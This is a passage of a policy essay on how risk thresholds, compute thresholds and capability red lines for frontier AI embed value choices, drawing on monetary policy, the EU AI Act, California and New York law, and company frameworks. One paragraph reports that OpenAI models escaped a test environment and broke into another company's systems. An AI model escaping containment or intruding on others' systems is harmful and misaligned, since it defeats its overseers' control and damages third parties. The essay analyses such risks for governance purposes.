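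The open letter gives politicians back some say over the trade-off, because the Governor has to explain it and the Chancellor replies by saying whether the balance seems right. HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026) is one such reply, sent on 30 April 2026 after inflation reached 3.3 per cent in March. Later that year the Governor, Andrew Bailey, in effect chose one of the options in the table and explained his choice publicly. He defended holding interest rates by citing the remit's warning about volatile output, and said that tolerating above-target inflation for a time was appropriate, according to City AM's *Bank of England to 'tolerate slow return' to inflation target*.

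### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

Regulators of chemicals and drugs use a similar split, between risk assessment and risk management. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, defined risk assessment as working out how likely a substance is to harm people. It defined risk management as deciding what to do about that risk in view of costs, law and politics. The four steps of assessment are to find out whether the substance can cause the harm, how the harm grows with the dose, how much of the substance people are exposed to, and what overall risk follows.

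The committee recognised that risk assessment involves policy choices as well as science, though people often cite its report as having given facts to scientists and values to politicians. It listed dozens of points at which an assessor must choose between scientifically plausible assumptions, such as when deciding whether benign tumours in rats count as evidence of cancer, or how to estimate the effects of small doses in people from large doses in animals. It called the rules for making these choices "risk assessment policy" and advised agencies to write them down in advance, so that nobody could choose an assumption to get a convenient answer in a particular case. It also advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation. The committee wanted agencies to distinguish assessment from regulatory decisions in their reasoning and documents, while the people doing the two kinds of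 work kept talking to each other.

A second committee revised this picture in its 1996 report, *Understanding Risk*. Its members were troubled by cases in which scientists had competently answered a question that the people at risk were not asking. An agency might calculate cancer deaths from a waste site, for example, while the neighbours worried about miscarriages or about having no say. By the time officials summarised the science and handed it over, it was too late to study anything else. The committee recommended that affected people help frame the problem before the analysis starts and return to it as results come in, so that analysis and discussion alternate. This approach still distinguishes factual claims from value judgements, but it no longer assumes that all the value judgements come at one end of the process.

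### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues propose a process for AI that resembles the Treasury's remit, with an extra stage because AI risks are so hard to estimate. Someone first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model of how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm, and find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold without added safeguards. Developers test for that capability. Compute is useful as a first filter because developers can forecast it before training starts. Models above the compute threshold get closer scrutiny and some precautionary security, but compute alone does not determine whether they can be released.

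Starting from risk helps a company treat different dangers consistently. A company that sets capability thresholds directly may unknowingly accept ten times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues also found that in 2024 companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe and paid little attention to how likely that was, which can make a threshold needlessly strict. A risk limit fixed beforehand also makes it harder for a company to decide that the risk is acceptable after all once it has an expensive model ready.

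Whoever sets the acceptable level of risk has to make value judgments about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a real danger. Copying another industry does not avoid these judgments. One survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. Maritime regulators borrowed aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths and measured the benefits by company revenue, but a scientific discovery made with an AI model may add little to anyone's revenue.

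Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. They mainly compare regulators with companies, which already make these choices implicitly every time they release a model. The claim is persuasive against companies, but it does not show that an appointed regulator is more legitimate than a legislature. A regulator that set the threshold itself would also have the goal independence that Debelle and Fischer would deny to a central bank.

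They also want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, because the estimates are so unreliable. A company might then keep a capability threshold that it estimates allows more risk than the limit, either because it has good reason to distrust the estimate or because the capability brings large benefits. The first reason is sensible. But whoever set the limit had already weighed the benefits, so a company that weighs them again replaces that judgement with its own.

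*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a later paper by the same three researchers and two colleagues, recommended that governments begin with high-level principles, closely oversee how developers apply them, and move towards specific rules as regulators gain expertise. This is realistic about what regulators know, but it means developers would propose most of the numbers for some years.

### From a statutory limit to a capability trigger

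An example with invented numbers shows how much a legislature would have to decide. Suppose it passes a law under which AI models may add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Five companies make models that matter for this risk, and the regulator gives each an equal share of the limit, 2 in 100,000. Analysts estimate that ten groups a year would try to use each company's model for such an attack and that good safeguards would stop 99 per cent of attempts. They then sort the models by how much help each could give such a group.

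| What the model can do | Added chance that a group with its help succeeds | Yearly risk without safeguards | Yearly risk with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain textbook biology | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 in 100,000 |
| Correct a novice's mistakes | 1 in 10,000 | 100 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Plan and supervise the whole project | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 |

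A company may release the textbook model as it is. A model that corrects a novice's mistakes needs safeguards. A model that can supervise the whole project is over the limit even with safeguards, so the company must stop. The regulator now has two capability triggers, and each depends on answers to questions that cannot be settled by biology, although both look like technical findings.

| Question | Answer in the example | Effect of another answer |
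|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | Biological attacks that kill more than 1,000 people | If the limit covered cyberattacks too, less of it would remain for biology, and the triggers would be stricter |
| Whose deaths? | Anyone's | If only attacks at home counted, and 1 in 20 happened there, companies could add 20 times as much risk worldwide |
| Over what period? | Attacks that a year's use makes possible, whenever they happen | If only attacks in the same year counted, and a quarter happened that fast, companies could add four times as much risk |
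| Compared with what? | A world without AI models | Compared with rivals' models already on sale, a similar new model would add almost nothing |
| Who may use up the limit? | Five companies, in equal shares | Shares in proportion to sales would leave a new company almost none |
| How should uncertainty count? | The regulator uses the best estimate | If the risk could be ten times higher and the regulator used that figure, the textbook model would need safeguards and the company would have to stop the novice-correcting one |

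Koessler and colleagues discuss most of these questions. They note that a 12-month period would suit companies' yearly planning, but that developing a biological weapon may take several years. They think the territory may have to be the whole world, because companies sell their models globally. They also warn that if the comparison lets each company assume its rivals will release dangerous models anyway, all of them can behave recklessly and blame one another.

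American rules for rocket launches show that the meaning of a risk limit depends on which dangers it covers. Regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, though comparing 30 with 100 would suggest that it had more than tripled.

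Legislators could answer most of the questions in the table without knowing any biology, and the answers would fit on a page of a statute. Uncertainty is harder for them to handle. Although a legislature can tell the regulator to use the cautious end of the range, experts decide how wide the range is, and in the example that width determines whether a company may release the model. This is a case of inductive risk, which a rule written in advance, as the 1983 committee recommended, reduces but does not remove.

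### What California and the European Union settled

Neither of the two most developed sets of rules for frontier models contains a statutory limit of this kind. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than \$1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

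The legislators therefore defined quite precisely which harms count, but not how likely a harm must be for the risk to be material. One company could treat a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of such an incident as material while another drew the line at 1 in 100, and the law gives no basis for saying which is right. The missing number matters less than it would in a law that banned models, because SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage these risks and to do what they have published.

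The gap would matter more under a draft federal bill by Anthropic that Politico obtained in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over \$1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model that might cause harm on roughly the scale California uses, if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge with evidence that could include reports from independent evaluators. TechSpot mentions no probability. Almost any capable model might conceivably contribute to 50 deaths, so unless the bill says how likely the harm must be, the judge would have to decide. American judges have already had to fill a similar gap in nuclear law, when they ruled on whether cost could affect "adequate protection".

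The EU left more open. Under the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, with measures proportionate to its severity and probability, but the Act sets no acceptable level of either. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that providers can sign to show that they comply. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, mostly in terms of capabilities, and its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify these tiers and criteria, allow a safety margin, and hold back a model if its risk fails the criteria. The Code requires every signatory to consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

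In Debelle and Fischer's terms, the companies have a good deal of goal independence in both places. A reasonable defence is that legislators could not have checked whether any company met a probability written into law in 2025, and a figure that nobody can check may only give false comfort. Published criteria at least let outsiders compare companies. But if two companies publish very different criteria and both comply, the public bears the risk from both, and no elected institution has said that either risk is acceptable.

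### When the cost of a limit appears only later

If Richardson is right that people settle their aims partly while choosing the means, politicians could not fix the acceptable risk beforehand. In the example above, suppose engineers find a stronger safeguard that stops 99.9 per cent of attempts. The risk from the most capable model falls to 1 in 100,000, so the company may now release it. But the safeguard also refuses one in five requests from legitimate vaccine researchers. The legislature never said how much lost research it would accept, because nobody knew the question would arise. Officials will decide that question whether they approve the safeguard or keep the ban.

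Monetary policy still has the same difficulty after almost thirty years of annual remits. Harrison and Waldron argue that the right weight on output depends on the kind of shock: it should be higher while a rise in petrol prices feeds directly into inflation, and lower once workers and firms start to build inflation into wages and prices. A Chancellor could hardly write a single number into the remit that suited both cases. Taylor, a member of the committee, asks in *Getting the right directions* how tight the tolerance around an inflation target should be, and says that such questions determine how workable a mandate is when real shocks arrive. Even a much stricter mandate leaves this kind of discretion. Bailey points out in *Remaining anchored* that under the gold standard, when the Bank of England had to exchange its notes for gold, it still had to balance that duty against the needs of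 trade.

Richardson's objection shows that politicians cannot hand over a goal once and leave experts with only technical choices, but prior limits can still be useful. A 2 per cent inflation target leaves the committee free to choose between 2.0 and 3.6 per cent after an energy shock, but a committee that aimed for 10 would be breaking its mandate. Inflation has averaged 2.5 per cent since 1997, against 7.3 per cent in the thirty years before, although it fell in most rich countries over that period, so the remit cannot account for the whole fall. In the AI example, legislators could have ruled out readings of the limit that differ by a factor of 80 by specifying whose deaths count and over what period.

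A workable version for AI would therefore go back and forth between legislators and experts. Legislators would decide the questions they can answer without technical help, and the expert body would publish the assumptions it had to add. The body would have to return to the legislators if meeting the limit meant giving up something they had not considered, such as the vaccine research. The yearly remit is a convenient model because AI changes too fast for a review every five years, and because changes made in a published letter would be visible enough to discourage a quiet loosening of the limit before an election.

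The Bank of England's open letter is harder to copy. Inflation triggers it, and the statisticians who measure inflation do not set interest rates. For AI, the trigger would have to be a risk estimate, and an expert body that produced its own estimate could avoid an awkward letter by estimating low. Companies have the same incentive. Koessler and colleagues suggest breaking a risk into stages and asking different assessors to estimate one stage each, which makes it harder for any of them to steer the total estimate. Even then, the letter might not come for a long time. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be more than a point from target perhaps 40 to 60 per cent of the time, but the Bank went ten years before its first letter. Inflation had stayed close to target in those years, whereas an AI body that wrote no letters for ten years might only have been lucky.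 A legislature would do better to require the letter every year, whatever the estimate, with the body's assumptions attached.

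## The value choices inside a compute threshold

Legislators in the EU, California and New York have not said how much AI risk is acceptable, but their laws set compute thresholds above which models are subject to extra duties. Defenders of these thresholds, such as Koessler and colleagues, want to use them only as a first filter. But even a first filter misses some dangerous models and burdens some harmless ones, and technical facts alone can't determine how many errors of each kind to accept.

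### Why regulators count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of these chips would need about five weeks to reach the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, and about a year to reach the $10^{26}$ threshold that California and New York use.

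Researchers have found that a model makes fewer errors as its developer trains it with more compute, a pattern described by scaling laws. Fewer errors usually mean more capability, and more capability usually means more potential for harm. Compute is also easy to check, because a company that rents out chips can confirm how much a developer used without seeing the model. Because compute costs money, a threshold mostly spares small firms.

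A capability test would track danger better than compute does, but nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas developers can forecast its compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. A working group wrote the report after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024.

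### What the count misses

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so models below a fixed threshold can eventually match the capability of those it was written to cover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. It cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers the link between compute and risk so uncertain and changeable that fixed thresholds are shortsighted. Heim and Koessler reply that algorithms improve gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust.

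Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected data, is harder to dismiss. Heim and Koessler estimate that it usually takes about 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training run, but report that fine-tuning and other later improvements can raise capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations stays below the EU's threshold after fine-tuning, but it might then perform like one trained with between $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ and $1.8 \times 10^{26}$.

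A developer can also copy much of a large model's ability into a smaller one through distillation, which means training the small model on the large one's answers. The small model may need far less compute than the large one did.

The count also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. Many models do better on hard problems when they reason longer or produce several answers and pick the best. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that policymakers who ignore this computation may underestimate a model's effect, because developers can trade it against training compute. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) compared the existing legal thresholds and found that all of them depend on training compute and none attaches a duty to run-time computation. This gap is hard to close with a similar rule because developers know the training total before release, but users decide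 afterwards how long to let a model run.

### How sure is sure enough

A regulator that relies on such a rough measure will make mistakes in both directions. The classic statement of this problem, called inductive risk, is Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, given how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

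Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument, holding that the same problem arises long before anyone accepts a conclusion. Her example was research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver in different years disagreed about how many showed cancer. Counting a doubtful slide as cancer risks needless regulation, while leaving it out risks harm to people. AI evaluators face a similar choice when a model's instructions for making a toxin contain one small error and they have to mark the attempt as a success or a failure.

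Richard Jeffrey had argued against Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. They should report how probable each one is and let others decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so whether a scientist should call it safe depends on its use. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted that the probability is correct.

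Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) responds to that objection by arguing that scientists can hedge their claims, for example by giving a range or saying only that something is possible, until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. He points to the way climate scientists report uncertainty to governments. Hedging does not fully answer Douglas, since someone still has to classify the slides, but scientists can report the doubtful ones separately.

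The reply is fairly convincing for an adviser but does not work for a regulator, because a model is either above the line or below it. A regulator cannot examine a model 0.3 per cent of the way, and if it waits for better evidence, developers release models unexamined, which has the same effect as accepting that they are safe. Jeffrey and Betz leave the decision to accept a claim to somebody else, and here that is the regulator, unless a legislature has already made the choice.

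### Three lines from the same facts

A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that examining a model costs \$10 million, and that examining a dangerous one always prevents the loss it would cause. The examination is worth its cost when

$$p \times L > K$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model is dangerous, $L$ is the loss and $K$ is the cost of the examination. If the loss is \$1 billion, the chance must exceed 1 per cent. If it is \$100 billion, the chance need only exceed 0.01 per cent.

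Suppose also that all the experts agree the chance is 0.01 per cent for a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations and rises tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Loss prevented | Chance at which examination pays | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| \$1 billion | 1 per cent | $10^{26}$ operations |
| \$10 billion | 0.1 per cent | $10^{25}$ operations |
| \$100 billion | 0.01 per cent | $10^{24}$ operations |

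The estimated loss from an attack can depend on whose deaths a government counts, even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people, including 100 of the government's own citizens, and the government values preventing a death at \$10 million. The loss is \$100 billion if it counts everyone and \$1 billion if it counts only its citizens, which moves the compute threshold by a factor of 100. Heim and Koessler report that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the largest training runs would take more than three years to get from the lower threshold to the higher one.

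With the threshold at $10^{24}$, developers examine 10,000 models of that size to find one dangerous one, at a total cost of \$100 billion. With the threshold at $10^{26}$, developers don't have to examine a model just below it, even though that model has almost a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous.

Experts would still have plenty to contribute. A steep risk curve would make the dispute over values less important. If the chance of danger rose a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in compute, the highest and lowest thresholds would be only ten times apart. If examinations caught only half of the dangerous models, every threshold in the table would double. But nobody has measured how the chance of danger rises with compute. A careful panel might say only that the chance at $10^{25}$ lies between 0.01 and 1 per cent. With a loss of \$10 billion, a regulator would set the threshold at $10^{24}$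 using the top of that range and at $10^{26}$ using the bottom. Betz's hedging would let the panel report honestly, but the regulator would still have to choose a threshold within that hundredfold range.

The cost of crossing the threshold matters as much as the loss. If a developer above the threshold only had to publish documents, at a cost of \$100,000, a loss of \$1 billion would justify a threshold of $10^{24}$. If it had to give up a model worth \$1 billion, a loss of \$100 billion would justify a threshold of $10^{26}$. A number chosen for one purpose may be badly wrong for another, which is a reason for caution when the EU's figure of $10^{25}$ appears elsewhere, as it does in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, covered in the section on current proposals.

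A legislature could make Jeffrey's division of labour work by writing into law the loss it wants to prevent, or the chance of danger above which a model needs examining. Experts would then estimate the curve and derive the compute threshold. Current laws give the threshold without a calculation. California's definition of a catastrophe starts at \$1 billion of damage. Using that figure in the example would yield the state's actual threshold, but only by coincidence, because the example's numbers are invented.

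### What counts, who carries the burden, and whether the line moves

To apply a compute threshold, the law has to say which operations count. The EU's AI Act suggests including the original training run, the generation of artificial training data, and fine-tuning. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes, and New York copied the wording. Heim and Koessler would count only the original run, since scaling laws describe that run and other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. They also argued that later training is small, with 14 per cent as the highest share they knew of for a large general-purpose model. That argument may be out of date, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make models use run-time computation well.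 Even at 14 per cent, the counting method can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. A model with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations in its original run would be below California's threshold by Heim and Koessler's count, but including later training would bring it to about $1.03 \times 10^{26}$, which is above the threshold.

Whether to cover distilled models is a similar question. According to an account in National Law Review, New York's law covers them and applies only where compute costs exceed \$100 million. The definition in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the law, contains neither test. Excluding distilled models leaves some capable ones outside the rules, while including them could burden a small company that trained a cheap model on a large one's answers.

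The burden of proof also differs. In the EU the figure is only a presumption, so a provider whose model exceeds it must argue that the model is an exception. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can also designate a model below the figure as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. In California and New York the figure is part of the definition, so officials cannot add a dangerous model that falls below it. A fixed definition is more predictable for companies and leaves officials less discretion, but it is poorly suited to unexpected risks.

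The rules on who must comply and who pays for oversight are choices about fairness and industrial policy. In both American states, a developer above the compute threshold must publish a full safety framework only if its yearly revenue, including affiliates, exceeded \$500 million. Revenue shows which companies can afford to comply, but a company that earns \$200 million can make a model just as dangerous. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, and charges large developers for the cost of running the office that oversees them.

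The least visible choice is whether the threshold should stay fixed, follow a level of capability, or follow the most advanced models. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A regulator that starts at $10^{26}$ and wants to keep catching models with that capability must lower the threshold to about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ after two years. A regulator that wants to catch only the most advanced models, whose compute grows fourfold a year, must instead raise it to $1.6 \times 10^{27}$, which is 144 times higher.

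Heim and Koessler see reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include evidence that existing models are fairly harmless, the growing number of smaller firms that can afford to cross it, and the possibility that society will learn to defend itself against older models. But a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen does not become safer because many other models can do the same.

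California's legislators openly chose to regulate models at the frontier, so people who disagree can at least see who made that choice. The legislators told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition so that it "applies to foundation models at the frontier", and acknowledged in the same act that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

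### Who set each line and who may move it

| Rule | Line | Who set it | Who may move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | $10^{25}$, as a presumption | European Parliament and Council | The Commission, by a delegated act that Parliament or Council may block |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Legislature and governor | The Legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by January 2027 |
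| New York's RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | Legislature and governor | The legislature, with any recommendations from a state office in yearly reports from January 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, rescinded January 2025) | $10^{26}$, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | President Biden | The Commerce Secretary, or any later president |

The American order set a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one, so its drafters did not think one figure suited every danger. It required developers above the threshold to report to the government. Congress never voted on the order, and President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. The choice and its reversal both had political authorization, but they also show how weak the commitment was.

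In California, experts have an advisory role by design. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which was vetoed, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. Early drafts of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General, who is elected in California. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the sponsors removed that power, among other changes, to address opponents' concerns. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* confirms that only the Legislature can now change the definition. This has a democratic advantage, though companies may have preferred it because legislatures are slow. The department must consider whether a definition is simple, whether outsiders can verify it and whether developers can tell in advance that it covers them.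 It does not have to consider how much danger Californians are willing to accept, so that question is left to the Legislature, which may not take it up.

New York adopted California's figures in 2026. As *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may make rules to carry out the act and consider extra reporting duties, but the text does not expressly authorize it to change the $10^{26}$ threshold.

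The EU delegated the most, since its Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but this power has not led to quick action. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Some experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported revising it. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called it outdated. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the first substantive amendment to the AI Act took effect in July 2026 and kept the duties on the largest general-purpose models.

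The Commission's power also rests on a debatable legal judgement that the threshold is a "non-essential" element of the act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 173*, a law firm's copy of part of the act's preamble, shows that legislators delegated the threshold under Article 290 of the EU's founding treaty, which lets the Commission amend only such elements. In the hypothetical calculation, moving the line from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ has the same effect as deciding that a catastrophe matters a tenth as much, which is hard to call non-essential. The legislators' best defence is that the figure only creates a presumption and that the Commission can designate dangerous models below it. Parliament or the Council can also block a change within three months, or six if the period is extended, and either can revoke the delegation. To use these powers well, they would need the Commission to publish the loss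 and the chance of danger it assumed in setting any new figure, which Article 51 does not require.

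## The value choices inside a capability red line

A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold has to examine it or report on it, but can usually then carry on. A red line is supposed to stop the developer altogether. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025, defines red lines as bans on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Other limits allow exceptions, but a red line against models that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would apply even to a model that could also help researchers find treatments that save 20,000 lives a year.

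| Kind of limit | What happens to the model | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Red line on that capability | Nobody may build or release it | Only a change in the rule |
| Capability threshold | The developer may release it with strong enough safeguards | Better safeguards |
| Risk threshold | The developer may release it if the estimated risk is below a set figure | A lower estimate |

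The 20,000 lives do not count under the red line, whereas under the other two limits they give the developer a reason to pay for safeguards. Anyone who wants a red line therefore has to explain why even a very large benefit should not matter.

### Reasons for an absolute ban

One reason for a red line is to protect a right. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps, which override ordinary arguments about the general good. European human rights law forbids torture even in a national emergency, and a government cannot defend it by showing that it worked. This reason suits bans on uses of AI better than bans on capabilities, because a model's ability to manipulate people wrongs nobody until someone uses it, unless exposing people to the danger is already a wrong.

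The campaign's organisers rely mainly on a second reason, that some harms are irreversible. Regulators usually learn from accidents, which they cannot do if the first one is a catastrophe. But almost any powerful technology has some tiny chance of causing irreversible harm, so the argument depends on a judgement about how likely the harm is. If the ban applies only above a certain likelihood, it is a risk threshold set very low.

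A ban can also be a rule of thumb for when nobody can reliably tell safe models from dangerous ones. Suppose 100 models have a certain capability. Ninety-nine are harmless and worth \$1 billion each, and one would cause \$1 trillion of damage. If testers approve every harmless model but catch the dangerous one only 80 per cent of the time, society's expected loss is about \$100 billion, so a ban is better. If they catch it 95 per cent of the time, the expected gain is about \$50 billion, so a ban is a mistake. The break-even detection rate is about 90 per cent.

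Better tests can remove the justification for a ban of the third kind, but not for one that protects a right. A law should therefore state which reason its ban relies on, and virologists or computer scientists have no special authority to choose that reason.

### The bans in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act forbade eight practices when legislators passed it in 2024. They include social scoring, manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. The legislators justified the bans mostly by appealing to rights, writing in the act's preamble that such practices contradict human dignity, freedom and equality. All eight bans apply to ways of building or using AI systems, and none forbids a general-purpose model because of how capable it is.

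Some of the bans have exceptions. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding kidnap victims or stopping a terrorist attack, and they normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first. The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a complete ban on live recognition, but national governments wanted exceptions. Many campaigners had hoped for stricter rules, but elected politicians weighed the benefits and wrote the exceptions into the law, where voters can see them.

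The legislators also kept control of the list of bans in Article 5. The European Commission can change the act's compute threshold itself, but it can only review the list each year and report to Parliament and the Council, which would have to pass a new law to change it. The Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the bans, but the Court of Justice has the final say on what the bans mean.

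### The campaign for an international agreement

The Global Call asked governments to agree on international red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The organisers offer examples, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but do not endorse any particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They argue that even rival states can agree on red lines because these are the lowest common denominator. At each of their workshops, participants raised the same six areas of concern, including weapons, loss of control and children's safety.

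Agreeing on which areas to restrict is easier than agreeing on the wording. One of the campaign's examples is a ban on AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". If "without explicit human authorization" describes what the model can do, the ban covers any model that could copy itself unasked, even if it never has. But the phrase could also refer to what the developer has permitted, in which case a company could comply by giving written authorization.

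Support for international red lines on AI grew in September 2026, when Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, backed them (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, 22 political leaders asked UN members to consider an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. But their statement was not binding and specified no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

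By late November the deadline almost certainly could not be met. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres was asking countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year.

### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

Without a treaty, companies set most of the limits on what their frontier models may be able to do. The Global Call's organisers cite one of OpenAI's limits as an example of a red line already in operation. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its Critical level for cybersecurity. But the promise lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and the company may release the model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Critical level is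 therefore a capability threshold.

A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Several outside experts told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*) that the models seemed to have reached this level. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, added that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the flaws in this attack might not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not say whether the models met its definition.

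On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a different model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" Astra's development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, described a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. Some work on Astra continued under stricter controls. It was up to OpenAI to decide whether a suspected Critical model required a full halt.

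OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra was Critical. Experts had watched it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turn them into a working attack. In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI then released the model, at first limiting its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group. The company's *Safety overview* called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

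The threshold led OpenAI to delay Astra for weeks and, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, to hold back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. But the framework gives no figure for "sufficiently minimize". In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, and other safeguards are meant to catch the requests it doesn't refuse. Whether that is enough depends on how much danger the public should bear in return for a better model. OpenAI's leadership decides this on the advice of an internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee.

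OpenAI also decided which dangers to include. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, a far higher bar than California's definition of a catastrophe. In 2025 it dropped persuasion from the framework, saying the danger did not fit its criteria and would be handled through usage rules. The EU's legislators had already banned harmful manipulation, and the Global Call's organisers list superhuman persuasion of large populations as a possible red line. No test result could have settled whether persuasion belonged on OpenAI's list, though the company may be right that it is less dangerous than a cyberattack.

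### What "significant uplift" leaves open

Many rules about biological weapons depend on uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone. Anthropic has separate levels for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on its policy, describes the level for known weapons as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High level, one below Critical, refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Neither definition contains a number, and the words "significantly" and "meaningful" have no fixed scientific meaning.

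The size of the uplift depends on who receives it. In this example the numbers are invented.

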